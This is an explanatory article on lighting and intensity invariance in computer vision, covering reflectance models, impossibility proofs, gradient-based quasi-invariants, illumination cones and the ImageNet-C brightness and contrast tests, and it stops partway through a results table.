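# Lighting and intensity invariance in computer vision: the requirement and how it is tested

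## How light changes an image, and what invariance asks of a model

A computer vision model takes an image and produces an output, such as the name of an object, its outline, or a movement for a robot arm. Illumination invariance means that the output for the same object does not change when only the lighting changes. For example, a model that names objects should label a mug as a mug at noon, under a desk lamp and at dusk. Intensity invariance is narrower and means that the output does not change when all pixel values increase or decrease together, as when an image becomes uniformly brighter. Both properties are all-or-nothing, so in practice researchers mostly measure lighting robustness, which means that performance falls little over a stated range of lighting.

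Lighting can change the image of an object without changing the object. One object can produce an essentially infinite number of different images as its position, pose, lighting and background vary, which Pinto, Barhomi and colleagues, in *Comparing State-of-the-Art Visual Features on Invariant Object Recognition Tasks*, called the "computational crux" of object recognition. Their experiments varied position, size and rotation. Moving an object mostly shifts the same pixel values to new places, whereas a change in lighting alters the values themselves, often all of them at once.

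### From the lamp to the pixel

Light leaves a source, strikes a surface, and part of it travels on to the camera. How much arrives depends in general on both the direction of the incoming light and the direction of the viewer, which makes for an awkward function of four angles. Vision researchers therefore usually start from the Lambertian surface, an ideal matte surface that looks equally bright from every viewing direction. Ho and Kriegman, in *On the Effect of Illumination and Face Recognition*, write its brightness as

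I = ρ · max(L · n, 0)

Here ρ is the albedo, the fraction of incoming light that the surface reflects. L is an arrow pointing towards the light, and its length is the light's strength. The surface normal n is an arrow of length 1 perpendicular to the surface. The product L · n equals the light's strength times the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. Under a light of strength 1, a surface with albedo 0.8 has brightness 0.8 if it faces the light directly and 0.4 if it tilts 60 degrees away.

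The "max" sets the brightness to zero wherever the surface faces away from the light. Ho and Kriegman call this an attached shadow. The formula leaves out cast shadows, where one part of an object blocks light from reaching another, because they depend on the whole shape and not on the surface at a single point. It also leaves out shine. Human skin is close enough to matte for the model to be useful, except where it is oily, as a forehead can be.

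The camera records only the product of albedo, light strength and the cosine of the surface's tilt from the light, so a single brightness value cannot determine which combination produced it. This causes much of the difficulty of the subject. A brightness of 0.4 could come from a surface with albedo 0.8 tilted 60 degrees away from the lamp, a surface with albedo 0.4 facing the lamp, or a surface with albedo 0.2 facing a lamp twice as strong.

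The colour a camera records also depends on both the light and the surface. The sensor has red, green and blue filters, and each recorded value is the product of the light's energy, the surface's reflectance and the filter's sensitivity at each wavelength, summed across the visible spectrum. A white wall under a reddish bulb can therefore give the same red, green and blue values as a reddish wall under a white bulb.

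The camera then makes changes of its own. For one colour channel, and leaving out several steps, the stored value is roughly

pixel = clip( T( g · H / w ) )

H is the light the sensor collects, which depends on the exposure (shutter speed and aperture). The ISO setting determines the gain g, which multiplies both the signal and the noise. The divisor w comes from white balance, which corrects for the colour of the light. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), a survey of phone cameras, explains that the camera estimates how strongly each filter responds to the light source and divides every pixel in that channel by the estimate. The camera usually makes this estimate from the picture itself, so an object's colour can change slightly when something else comes into view. Auto exposure has a similar effect on brightness. If a lamp dims by half and the camera doubles its exposure time, the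 picture may hardly change.

T is the tone curve, which compresses the sensor's range into the smaller range of an ordinary image file. The textbook version is gamma encoding, which *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) gives as p′ = A · p^γ, with γ between 0 and 1. With the common value of 1/2.2, and a scale on which full brightness is 1, a surface of brightness 0.18 is stored as about 117 out of 255. Doubling the light raises the stored value to about 160, a factor of 1.37. Under a power curve, multiplying the light by a constant still multiplies every stored value by the same factor, but the effect of adding light depends on how bright the pixel already is. An extra 0.1 raises a dark pixel (0.1) by about 33 levels and a bright one (0.8) by about 13.

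According to *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021), virtually no camera applies only the simple gamma curve, and different camera models render the same scene in different colours. Most modern cameras also use local tone mapping, which treats different parts of a picture differently. A change that multiplies all the light in a scene by the same factor can therefore change the pixel values by different factors.

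Finally, clipping removes detail where a pixel would exceed the highest recordable value or fall below the lowest. If two neighbouring patches have stored values of 150 and 200 and an edit doubles both, each ends up at the maximum of 255. The edge between them disappears, and halving the values afterwards does not restore it. Sensors also clip, and small ones clip sooner. *Mobile Computational Photography* gives a typical phone sensor 1,024 tonal levels per pixel, compared with 4,096 to 16,384 for a large-sensor camera.

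### Kinds of lighting change

Sorting lighting changes by their effect on pixel values is useful because a model can handle one kind and fail on another.

| Change | Effect on the pixels | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform scaling | One factor multiplies every value | A stronger or weaker lamp |
| Offset | The same amount adds to every value | Scattered light, reflections from nearby surfaces |
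| Light colour | Each colour channel has its own factor | Daylight giving way to a warm bulb |
| Direction | The factor differs from point to point; shadows and highlights move | The sun crossing the sky, a lamp on the other side |
| Loss of information | Different values collapse into one, or noise swamps them | Glare, overexposure, near darkness |

A single model covers the first three rows. Van de Sande, Gevers and Snoek (2010), in *Evaluating Color Descriptors for Object and Scene Recognition*, used what they call the diagonal-offset model. It relates a pixel's colour under an unknown light (R, G, B) to its colour under a reference light (R′, G′, B′):

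R′ = a · R + o₁
G′ = b · G + o₂
B′ = c · B + o₃

If a, b and c are equal and the offsets are zero, only the intensity has changed. Within a small enough patch, colourless shadows and shading also count as intensity changes. If a, b and c all equal 1 and the three offsets are equal, the result is a pure shift, which van de Sande and colleagues attribute to diffuse light, highlights under a white lamp, light reflected between surfaces and the sensor's sensitivity to infrared. Unequal factors describe a change in the colour of the light, and the full model also allows unequal offsets. The model is called diagonal because a, b and c sit on the diagonal of its matrix, so each channel changes independently of the others. This is exact only if each colour filter responds to a very narrow band of wavelengths.

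Simple arithmetic can undo the changes this model describes. Subtracting neighbouring pixels cancels an offset, and taking a ratio between channels cancels a common factor. Many methods for removing the effect of light use these operations. Van de Sande and colleagues tested such methods on photographs of 1,000 objects, to which they added the intensity changes digitally. The image descriptors (numerical summaries of image patches) that should in theory tolerate a change of intensity mostly did, while plain colour histograms did badly. Every descriptor got worse at very large scaling factors, because these push some pixels past the maximum value, where they are clipped, and the algebra assumes no clipping.

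Changing the direction of the light can change brightness by different factors across an image. When a lamp moves from direction s to direction l, the brightness of a matte point is multiplied by (l · n) / (s · n), where n is the direction the surface faces at that point. This ratio is the same everywhere on a flat sheet of paper, so its brightness scales uniformly, but on a face it differs between the two sides of the nose. A model that handles uniform brightness changes perfectly may therefore still fail when a lamp moves, and a test that only brightens images cannot reveal that failure.

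### Why a model should ignore light

The main argument for invariance is that light rarely changes what an object is. A relit photograph of a street contains the same cars with the same outlines. Liu, Das and colleagues (2026) use this to make training data in *Lighting-aware Unified Model for Instance Segmentation*. They change the lighting of a labelled image and keep its labels, bounding boxes and object masks, which remain valid.

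People also cope well with changes in lighting. In *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026) write that theories of human vision often propose that the visual system estimates the light in a scene and then compensates for it. They add that models trained on artificially altered lighting are still less robust than people.

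Moving a lamp can change the image of a face more than replacing the person does. Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997), in *Face Recognition*, used photographs of 25 men without glasses, beards or moustaches. The camera and the position of the head stayed fixed, and the lamp stood either on the left or on the right. They counted a face as missed if the difference between its two photographs was larger than the difference between one of them and a photograph of another man lit from the same side. When they compared raw pixel values, they missed all 25 faces, and each face was confusable with every other one. A smile caused no misses when they compared the whole face.

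Adini and colleagues then tried 107 image-processing methods that other researchers had thought fairly insensitive to light, including edge maps, brightness gradients and filters modelled on cells in the visual cortex. Most still missed more than half of the faces. The best missed 20%, or five men out of 25. The better methods responded to horizontal features such as eyes and mouths, perhaps partly because the lamp moved sideways, which disturbs horizontal features less than vertical ones. When the lamp moved only from the left to the centre, the best methods missed 8%.

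Human subjects tested on the same faces identified more than 97% of new upright images correctly. With the faces upside down, their accuracy under new lighting fell to 89%. Turning a picture over does not change its edges or contrasts, so Adini and colleagues took the drop as a sign that people draw on knowledge of faces as well as early filtering. The study is small, includes only one lamp movement, and tests fixed filters rather than trained models, but it shows that a change in lighting can alter an image more than a change of face does.

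Some tasks depend on recognizing the lighting, such as telling whether a street lamp is on or what time of day a photograph shows. Zhu and colleagues test their model partly on naming the type of lighting in a picture, and they argue that a model should represent light explicitly instead of learning to discard it. This is compatible with invariance, because a model can represent the lighting and still label a mug the same way when the lighting changes.

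### The formal definition

Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, in *In Search of Illumination Invariants*, set out the definition that this literature uses. Take a set O of objects and a set S of lighting conditions, and let Q(o, s) be the image of object o under light s. A function f of images is invariant to illumination if

f(Q(o, s)) = f(Q(o, l)) for every object o in O and all lights s and l in S.

The function f returns a label if the model is a classifier, an outline if it is a segmentation model, and a movement if it controls a robot. Intensity invariance has the same form, but the change of light only scales the pixel values by a and shifts them by b: f(a · I + b) = f(I), for any image I and any positive a.

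A function that returns "mug" for every image satisfies this definition, so Chen and colleagues also require an invariant to be discriminative, meaning that it gives different values for at least some images. They prove that no function of one image meets both requirements, even for matte objects under a single distant lamp. Adding more kinds of lighting to S leaves fewer functions that stay constant across them, while narrowing the range of objects in O makes the task easier, so calling a model "invariant to lighting" means little without specifying both sets.

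### Invariant answers and invariant features

A neural network computes its answer in stages, and the numbers it produces along the way are its internal features. The definition of invariance can apply to the final answer or to these features. If the features at some stage are identical under two lamps, and everything after that stage depends only on them, the answer must be identical too. But the answer can also stay the same when the features change considerably, as long as the change doesn't cross the boundary between "mug" and "bowl". If the image was already close to that boundary, a small change can be enough to cross it.

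Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) proposed a direct measure of feature invariance in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*. They treat each unit in a network as a detector that "fires" when its output passes a threshold, which they set so that the unit fires on about 1% of random inputs. This percentage is the global firing rate, G. They then find the inputs that excite the unit most, alter them slightly, for instance by rotating them, and measure how often the unit still fires. This is the local firing rate, L. The invariance score is L / G. A unit that fires on 1% of random inputs and on every altered version of the inputs that excite it most scores 100. A unit that is always on scores only 1, because both its rates are 1. Dividing by G therefore prevents a constant unit from counting as highly invariant, as the word "discriminative" does in the formal definition.

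Goodfellow and colleagues score a whole network by averaging over only its highest-scoring units, because a good network might use some units to record an object's orientation and others to record its identity. Similarly, a few units can track the lighting without harm if the network's answer does not depend on them.

In a network with built-in tolerance to small movements, the invariance score for rotation in depth rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second, and the score for a sliding striped pattern rose from 68.7 to 95.3. Extra layers helped only modestly in the stacked autoencoder, a plainer design. Goodfellow and colleagues tested movement and rotation but not lighting, though they mention that the method could examine it by filming a scene while the light changes.

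Recent work compares whole sets of features, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. *Learning to See through Illumination Extremes with Event Streaming* (2026) examined the image encoders of two Qwen vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Similarity to the features of the original image fell from about 0.98 to about 0.65 under extreme changes of brightness. *PI-Light* (2026) reports similarities of at least 0.97 for the last layer of DINOv2, a widely used image encoder, for the same scene under different lighting. Degrading the scene under constant light lowered the similarity to about 0.90. The two papers tested different encoders under different changes, so the figures can't be used to rank the encoders, but they suggest that feature invariance can be good under moderate relighting and poor at the extremes.

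Goodfellow and colleagues also describe a tension between selectivity and robustness. A useful feature responds to one thing and ignores irrelevant changes, but making it ignore more tends to make it respond to less. Van de Sande and colleagues found an example of this when they lit objects with one to three white lamps from different angles. A descriptor built to tolerate changes in light colour did worse than others without this tolerance. The colour of the light never changed in that test, so the extra tolerance discarded useful information without any benefit, and they called the descriptor "too invariant".

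Training a model to ignore lighting can also make current systems worse at tasks that depend on colour. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) trained a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. They randomly altered the colours in the training images so that the model would ignore the lighting. On real tasks that required telling colours apart, such as picking the red ball and not the blue one, it succeeded at most 48.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the model without that training.

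### Measuring how far a model falls short

Full invariance is unattainable, so in practice tests have to score partial success. Three measures are common, and they can give conflicting results for the same model.

Accuracy drop is the accuracy under reference lighting minus the accuracy under changed lighting. Prediction consistency is the share of objects for which the model gives the same answer under different lighting, whether right or wrong. Worst-case accuracy is the share of objects that the model gets right under every lighting condition tested.

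Suppose a model has to name ten objects under two lamps. It recognises six under both lamps, two only under lamp A and two only under lamp B. Its accuracy is 80% under each lamp, so the accuracy drop is zero, and a report that gave only this figure would make the model look perfectly robust. Yet the model gives different answers under the two lamps for four of the ten objects. Worst-case accuracy, which counts only the objects recognised under both lamps, is 60%. Prediction consistency is also 60% here, because the model never gives an object the same wrong answer under both lamps.

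The gap between average and worst-case accuracy can grow quickly with the number of lighting conditions. With two lamps and 80% accuracy under each, worst-case accuracy is between 60% and 80%. With five lamps, it is between zero and 80%, and it reaches zero if the model fails on a different fifth of the objects under each lamp. Adding a lighting condition can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it, so worst-case results are comparable only between tests that use the same set of conditions.

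Consistency has the opposite weakness, because a model can score well by repeating the same wrong answer. A model that answers "mug" to every image is 100% consistent. Liu and colleagues note that the consistency penalty they use in training has this problem. It penalizes disagreement between the two versions of an image but not errors the model makes on both, so they combine it with an ordinary penalty for wrong answers.

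Accuracy drop also needs careful interpretation, because it depends on the model's original accuracy and the severity of the test. Liu and colleagues divide the drop by the original score to get a relative figure. On one public photo collection, retraining only the last stage of a segmentation model improved its accuracy but made it slightly less robust, raising its relative drop under severe relighting from 1.80% to 2.33%. Averaged over all severities, even their models without lighting-specific training lost very little accuracy, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the mildness of the alterations rather than the strength of the models.

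## Why no model can be fully invariant to lighting

A film projector can throw any picture onto a white wall, and a perfect mirror can show any scene, so two photographs of the same wall or mirror may have nothing in common. Chen and colleagues proved that this problem remains even with the simplest light and material. For any two images, such as a photograph of a mug and a photograph of a bowl, there is a matte object that looks exactly like the first image under one distant lamp and exactly like the second under another.

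An invariant function gives the same value for an object under every light. For any two images, some matte object produces both under different lights, so the function must give both images the same value. A model that was invariant for all matte objects would therefore have to give every image the same label, such as "mug".

According to Adini and colleagues, Moses and Ullman had already proved a similar result for objects made of independent patches in space. Chen and colleagues' result is stronger because it applies to continuous surfaces, whose patches have to join up.

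### Constructing the object

Put the camera directly above the surface, looking down. At each point, let p be the slope of the surface from left to right across the image and q the slope from bottom to top. The arrow N = (−p, −q, 1) is then perpendicular to the surface, and dividing it by its own length gives the unit normal n. If a pixel has brightness I under light s and brightness J under light l, the formula for matte surfaces gives

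I = ρ (s · n)
J = ρ (l · n)

The two images supply I and J, and the lights are free to choose. The unknowns are the albedo ρ and the slopes. Multiplying the first equation by l · n and the second by s · n makes their right-hand sides equal, so the albedo cancels:

(I·l − J·s) · N = 0

N can replace n here because its length does not affect whether the product is zero. This equation involves only the shape. At each point, it fixes the surface's slope along one direction but not across that direction.

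The surface is built by choosing heights along one edge of the image, then following the direction I·l − J·s from point to point and adding up the rises and falls. Chen and colleagues prove that exactly one such path runs through each point and that every path reaches the edge of the image at both ends, so the heights fit together into one smooth surface. Different starting heights give different surfaces, so a family of objects fits the same two images. Once the shape is known, either of the original equations gives the albedo.

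A row of three pixels is enough to see this work. Let the first image be I = (2, 2, 1) and the second J = (4, 2, 2). The first light, s = (1, 0, 0), shines horizontally from the right, and the second, l = (0, 0, 1), shines straight down from the camera. Assume that q is zero. Then I·l − J·s is (−J, 0, I), and its product with N is J·p + I. Setting this to zero gives a slope of p = −I/J. (Chen and colleagues use the same two lights as an illustration, but the formula they print for the height leaves out the minus sign.)

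| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness I, light from the right | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Brightness J, light from above | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Slope, −I/J | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Length of N | 1.118 | 1.414 | 1.118 |
| Albedo, J × length of N | 4.47 | 2.83 | 2.24 |
| Albedo with both lights five times stronger | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

These values reproduce both images. At the first pixel, N is (0.5, 0, 1). The light from above gives a brightness of 4.47 × 1 / 1.118 = 4, and the light from the right gives 4.47 × 0.5 / 1.118 = 2. The second pixel gives 2 and 2, and the third gives 2 and 1. An albedo above 1 is impossible, but making both lights five times stronger and dividing every albedo by five leaves the images unchanged.

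The resulting object is a bent ramp that descends to the right. Ho and Kriegman get a gentler shape by placing the two lamps 45 degrees to either side of the camera, which makes the slope (I − J) / (I + J). For the same three pixels the slopes are −1/3, 0 and −1/3, and for any pair of images the surface never slopes more than 45 degrees along a row. If the rows do not tilt towards each other, the albedo at each point is the average of the two brightnesses, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 1.41. The paint on the object is therefore roughly a blend of the two photographs, and its relief produces the difference between them. Their example is an object that looks like Marilyn Monroe under one lamp and Cary Grant under the other, though they add that the object is "unlikely to be face-like".

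### The conditions of the proof

The proof requires images whose brightness is positive everywhere and changes smoothly. Real photographs have sharp edges, but Chen and colleagues argue that this matters little, because smooth images can approximate images with sharp edges as closely as one likes.

The two equations hold only where light reaches the surface, so no part of the constructed object can face away from either lamp or block its light from another part. The ramp meets this condition because it faces the horizontal lamp everywhere and each part is lower than the part behind it. For the general case, Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable choice of starting heights avoids both kinds of shadow.

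The equations leave out light that bounces from one part of an object to another. Chen and colleagues deal with these interreflections by making the object darker and the lamps brighter. If the albedo falls to a tenth and the lamps become ten times stronger, light that bounces once keeps its brightness, while light that bounces twice falls to a tenth. Repeating this brings the object's two images as close as desired to the two target images. Because the match is only approximate, this version of the theorem covers only continuous functions, whose values change little when the image changes little. A typical neural network's scores for each label are continuous in this sense.

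Even someone who knew exactly where both lamps stood could not tell with certainty whether two images showed one object or two, because the construction works for almost any two lamp positions fixed in advance. A model that estimates the light and then corrects for it has the same limit. A better camera would not help either, because the proof already assumes perfect measurements.

More images of the object do help, which Ho and Kriegman explain by counting unknowns and measurements. A matte object has two unknowns at each point, height and albedo, and two images supply two measurements, so some object can usually match both images. Three images supply three measurements, which generally determine the albedo and the normal at every pixel if the lights are known. But normals computed from unrelated images usually don't fit together into a surface, which shows that the images are not of the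 same object.

### The direction of the image gradient

Although complete invariance is impossible, some properties of an image change much less than others when the light moves. The one that Chen and colleagues recommend is the direction of the image gradient. The gradient at a pixel is an arrow that points towards the steepest increase in brightness, and its length is the rate of increase. For a matte surface,

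gradient = ρ (κᵤ sᵤ û + κᵥ sᵥ v̂) + (s · n) ∇ρ

Here û and v̂ are the directions in which the surface curves most and least, κᵤ and κᵥ are the curvatures in those directions, and sᵤ and sᵥ are the components of the light along them. ∇ρ is the gradient of the albedo. The first term comes from the shape of the surface and the second from changes in its albedo.

On a flat poster the curvatures are zero and only the paint term remains. Moving the lamp changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so the direction is a true invariant for flat matte objects. Ho and Kriegman point out that it is also discriminative. The theorem does not contradict this, because the objects it constructs are not flat.

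On a curved surface with uniform paint, only the shape term remains. Suppose the surface curves four times as strongly along û as along v̂, and the lamp shines from a direction 60 degrees away from û. The gradient then points about 23 degrees away from û, because the stronger curvature along û outweighs the light's larger component along v̂. On a cylinder κᵥ is zero, so the gradient always lies along û. On a sphere the two curvatures are equal, so the gradient is 60 degrees away from û, in line with the lamp.

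Chen and colleagues turn this into a probability. If the light is equally likely to come from any direction and the paint is uniform, the probability density of a gradient with components u and v is proportional to

exp( −[ (u/κᵤ)² + (v/κᵥ)² ] / 2σ² )

where σ describes how much the strength of the light varies. Gradients of equal probability form ellipses that stretch along the direction of greater curvature, and the ellipses become thinner as the curvatures become less equal. *What's In A Patch, I* draws a related conclusion: *What's In A Patch, I* (2017) notes that a gradient at a single point could come from a cylinder or a sphere, but that the cylinder is in a sense the likelier source, because it would produce the same gradient direction under other lights too.

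To test the idea on real objects, Chen and colleagues built a dome with 64 photographic flashes and used a fixed camera to photograph 20 objects under each flash, producing 1,280 images. The objects included folded cloth, a computer keyboard, cups, plants and an umbrella. They then compared the gradients at the same pixel under different flashes, using more than 20 million samples. The most common angle between two gradients was zero, as the theory predicts, with a spread around it. Gradient direction is therefore insensitive to lighting but not invariant to it. Chen and colleagues call such a property a semi-invariant, and others call it a quasi-invariant.

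The length of the gradient is much less reliable because it varies drastically with the direction of the light. Most edge detectors depend on this length, which may help explain why edge maps did poorly in Adini and colleagues' tests with faces.

Osadchy, Jacobs and Lindenbaum (2007), in *Surface Dependent Representations for Illumination Insensitive Image Comparison*, examined where gradient direction works and where it fails. It suits surfaces that change quickly in one direction and slowly in the other, such as cylinders, creases and the borders between areas of paint. Even there the gradient can reverse, as it does on a roof when the sun moves and the darker side becomes the lighter one. But it usually stays perpendicular to the ridge, so it can help to treat opposite directions as the same. On a smooth white ball, the gradient at every point is directed towards the brightest spot, so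 it depends entirely on the lamp.

Osadchy and colleagues knew of no quasi-invariant for smooth surfaces that curve about equally in all directions, so they improved the way images of these surfaces are compared. When the light on a smooth surface changes, neighbouring pixels change together, so adding up the differences pixel by pixel counts nearly the same evidence many times. Before comparing the images, they applied a filter that removes the correlation between neighbouring pixels. The filtered images are no less sensitive to light, but the repeated evidence counts for less in the comparison.

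They also showed that two other common methods are nearly equivalent to comparing gradient direction. One compares small windows after equalising their average brightness and contrast, and the other compares the normalised outputs of filters that respond to brightness changes in particular directions. Choosing one of these methods over another therefore won't help much with a smooth white ball.

### Ratios of two images

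Jacobs, Belhumeur and Basri (1998), in *Comparing images under variable illumination*, divided one image by another, pixel by pixel. If both show the same matte object in the same pose, the albedo cancels, leaving only (s · n) / (l · n), the factor by which moving the lamp changes the brightness at each point.

A mug might have dark lettering with an albedo of 0.2 and an albedo of 0.8 elsewhere. Dividing one photograph of the mug by another taken under different lighting removes the lettering, because each albedo is divided by itself. The resulting ratio depends on the mug's shape and changes gradually across its surface. Dividing a photograph of the mug by one of a differently printed mug leaves traces of both designs. Jacobs and colleagues found that the ratio is simpler when both images show the same object, and they based a measure of similarity on this. The ratio also contains information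 about two of the three distinct values in the surface's Hessian matrix, which describes how the surface's slopes change from point to point.

A simple ratio between two images is evidence that they show the same object, but not proof. Jacobs and colleagues themselves showed that for any two images, some object and some pair of lights could produce both, so no hard rule can separate images of one object from images of different objects. In the three-pixel example, the ratio is (0.5, 1, 0.5), which a bent ramp explains. For two unrelated photographs, the ramp would need a new bend wherever either photograph had an edge.

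### Models of an object already seen

Much more is possible when a system already has images of the object under several lights. *What Is the Set of Images of an Object* (Belhumeur and Kriegman, 1998) examines what all the images of one object in a fixed pose have in common. It treats an image with n pixels as a point in n-dimensional space. Because light is additive, a photograph taken with two lamps on is the sum of the photographs taken with each lamp alone. Brightening a lamp multiplies its photograph by a constant. The set of images is closed under these two operations, so it forms a convex cone. Belhumeur and Kriegman call this the illumination cone, and every object has one, whatever its shape and material.

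For a convex matte object, a few photographs can determine the whole cone. Three numbers describe the direction and strength of a distant lamp, so every image without shadows is a weighted sum of three basis images. Setting negative values in that sum to zero produces the shadows, and adding the resulting images together gives the image under any number of lamps. Three photographs under different lamps are often enough to find the basis images, even if the lamps' positions are unknown. Some objects need up to five, because each visible point must be out of shadow in at least three photographs.

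The complete cone has as many dimensions as there are distinct directions in which the visible surface faces, which is 1 for a flat object and n for a sphere. Ho and Kriegman calculate that defining the cone exactly for a typical image of 200 by 200 pixels would take about 1.6 billion images, or 64,000 gigabytes. But Belhumeur and Kriegman conjectured that most of the cone lies close to a space of few dimensions, and their images of a cardboard box and a tennis ball supported this. The variation in the box's images dropped sharply after three dimensions, one for each visible face, while the tennis ball's fell more slowly. For both objects, it fell at least a hundredfold within the first fifteen dimensions.

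Later work explained why so few dimensions suffice. A point on a matte surface collects light from a whole hemisphere and so blurs the details of the lighting, in the way that a low-pass filter removes high notes from a sound. Spherical harmonics, which are patterns on a sphere that play the part of pure tones, make this precise. There is one pattern of degree 0, three of degree 1 and five of degree 2. According to Ho and Kriegman, these three degrees contain more than 99% of the energy (the sum of squares) of the cosine rule by which a matte surface responds to light. An image of a convex matte object is therefore approximately a weighted sum of nine basis images:

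I ≈ l₁I₁ + l₂I₂ + … + l₉I₉

The weights describe the lighting. Each basis image is the albedo multiplied by a simple expression in the components of the surface normal, such as x, xy or x² − y², so a system can calculate all nine directly from the object's shape and albedo. Most of them could not be photographed, because they correspond to lighting that is negative in some directions.

Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Guaranteed Illumination Models for Non-Convex Objects*, note that the nine-dimensional approximation captures about 98% of the energy on average for randomly placed lamps, but has no guarantee of accuracy under extreme lighting. It is ineffective for objects with hollows and projections because their cast shadows have sharp edges.

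Zhang and colleagues therefore built cones with a worst-case guarantee for one known matte object of any shape in a fixed pose, assuming a sensor that never clips. Their test accepts every image close enough to one that the object could produce under the allowed lighting, and rejects every image far enough from all such images. The number of example images sufficient for the guarantee grows in proportion to 1 / (α⁴ε⁴), where α is the level of background light and ε is the permitted error, so halving the background light multiplies the number by 16.

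Chen and colleagues tested gradient direction on faces, which allows a comparison with these models. They used 450 images of ten people, each under 45 lighting conditions. The system had one frontally lit image of each person and used the statistics from the 20 objects on the dome to match every other image to the person whose gradients agreed best. Error rates for the other methods came from earlier work, which trained each method on all the images with the lamp within 12 degrees of the camera.

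| Method | Errors, lamp at 12–25° | Errors, lamp at 25–50° | Errors, lamp at 50–77° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of pixel values | 0% | 11.7% | 65.0% |
| Three basis images, no shadows | 0% | 1.7% | 12.9% |
| Illumination cone, attached shadows | 0% | 0.8% | 9.3% |
| Gradient direction | 0% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Illumination cone, cast shadows as well | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gradient direction did better than every method except the most complete cone, which needed more images and much more computation. Its statistics came from cups and keyboards but worked on faces, which suggests that they reflect surfaces in general. But the test was easy, with only ten people in a fixed pose. The single reference image also always had frontal light, whereas Adini and colleagues moved the lamp from one side of the face to the other.

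The last method's perfect score doesn't conflict with the theorem. For any two of these photographs, there is an object that would produce both, but that object was not one of the ten people photographed.

### How far the theorem reaches

We will use "the relief" to mean the constructed object that resembles both the mug and the bowl. A model that labels the ordinary mug and bowl correctly will change its answer about the relief when the lamp moves, so it is not invariant. To become invariant, it would have to mislabel the mug or the bowl. No sensible designer would accept this, since mugs and bowls are common and the relief would hardly ever occur by chance. Its paint and slopes would have to match each other at every pixel, and the two lamps would have to be in the right places.

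A model with accurate assumptions about real objects can therefore be right nearly always. If one in a million of the objects shown to a model were reliefs of this kind, it could get all of them wrong and everything else right and still be 99.9999% accurate. The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible matte object, but it does not limit accuracy on likely ones, so it does not explain a failure to recognise an ordinary mug under a desk lamp. Adini and colleagues likewise noted that the earlier result of Moses and Ullman need not apply to restricted classes of objects.

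Rarity offers less protection when someone builds the object on purpose, because the proof shows what shape and paint to use. It also offers less protection when the task depends on albedo, because a grey card in strong light can look the same as a white card in weak light, and both are common. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Jacobs, Belhumeur and Basri that under arbitrary diffuse lighting, an object's albedos cannot be recovered exactly, even when its shape is known precisely. A model that has to tell a grey shirt from a white one must therefore rely on the rest of the scene.

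## Testing with digitally altered images

The theorem sets no limit on a model's accuracy with ordinary mugs and bowls, so only a test can show how accurate it is. The easiest test starts from photographs that people have already labelled. A program changes the pixel values, for instance by brightening every image, and the tester checks whether the model still answers correctly. This requires no lamps or new photographs, and one collection of images can supply thousands of test cases.

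### Brightness and contrast in ImageNet-C

The standard example is ImageNet-C, a corruption benchmark (a test set made by applying fixed digital changes to existing images). *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it. The images come from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption to them, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Brightness and contrast are the two that mainly imitate a change in lighting.

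The paper describes both only in words, but the code released with it gives the exact operations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the brightness corruption takes the largest of a pixel's three colour values, V, and replaces it with

V′ = min(V + c, 1)

where c is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the severity. The other two values grow by the same factor, so the hue stays the same. At the third level, a brown pixel of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) becomes (0.7, 0.525, 0.35), an increase of 75%. A pixel a quarter as bright, (0.1, 0.075, 0.05), becomes four times brighter. A stronger lamp would multiply both by the same factor. At the fifth level, every pixel with a V of 0.5 or more ends up at 1, which wipes out the shading among those pixels.

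The contrast corruption moves each value x towards μ, the average of its colour channel over the whole image:

x′ = μ + k (x − μ)

The factor k, which multiplies each pixel's difference from the channel average, is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, depending on severity. If the average is 0.5, patches of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.515 and 0.485 at the highest severity, only about 8 levels apart out of 255. This change is a uniform scaling plus an offset for each channel. A model invariant to both would lose accuracy only through rounding and compression, but the rounding is coarse. At the highest severity, each stored level covers about 20 of the original ones.

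ImageNet-C's brightness and contrast corruptions only brighten images or lower their contrast, so neither makes images uniformly darker. Each corruption is also sampled at only five levels, and covering every level between them takes a mathematical proof.

To put corruptions of unequal difficulty on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

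corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five levels, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. A second version, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error rate on the unedited images, so it measures only the increase in error caused by the edits.

Suppose a network misclassifies 23.9% of the unedited images, and 25%, 27%, 30%, 35% and 43% of the images at five levels of brightening. AlexNet's average error on brightened images is 56.5%, so its five rates add up to 282.5. The network's five rates add up to 160, so its corruption error is 160 / 282.5, or 57%. The relative corruption error subtracts each network's error on unedited images from each of its five rates before dividing. AlexNet's error on unedited images is 43.5%, so the totals fall to 40.5 for the network and 65 for AlexNet, and the result is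 40.5 / 65, or 62%. The five brightness rates are invented, but both results match the published scores of ResNet-50, a network from 2015.

| Network | Error on unedited images | Brightness | Contrast | Brightness, relative | Contrast, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 75% | 86% | 86% | 102% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 68% | 80% | 82% | 98% |
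| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 69% | 78% | 67% | 87% |
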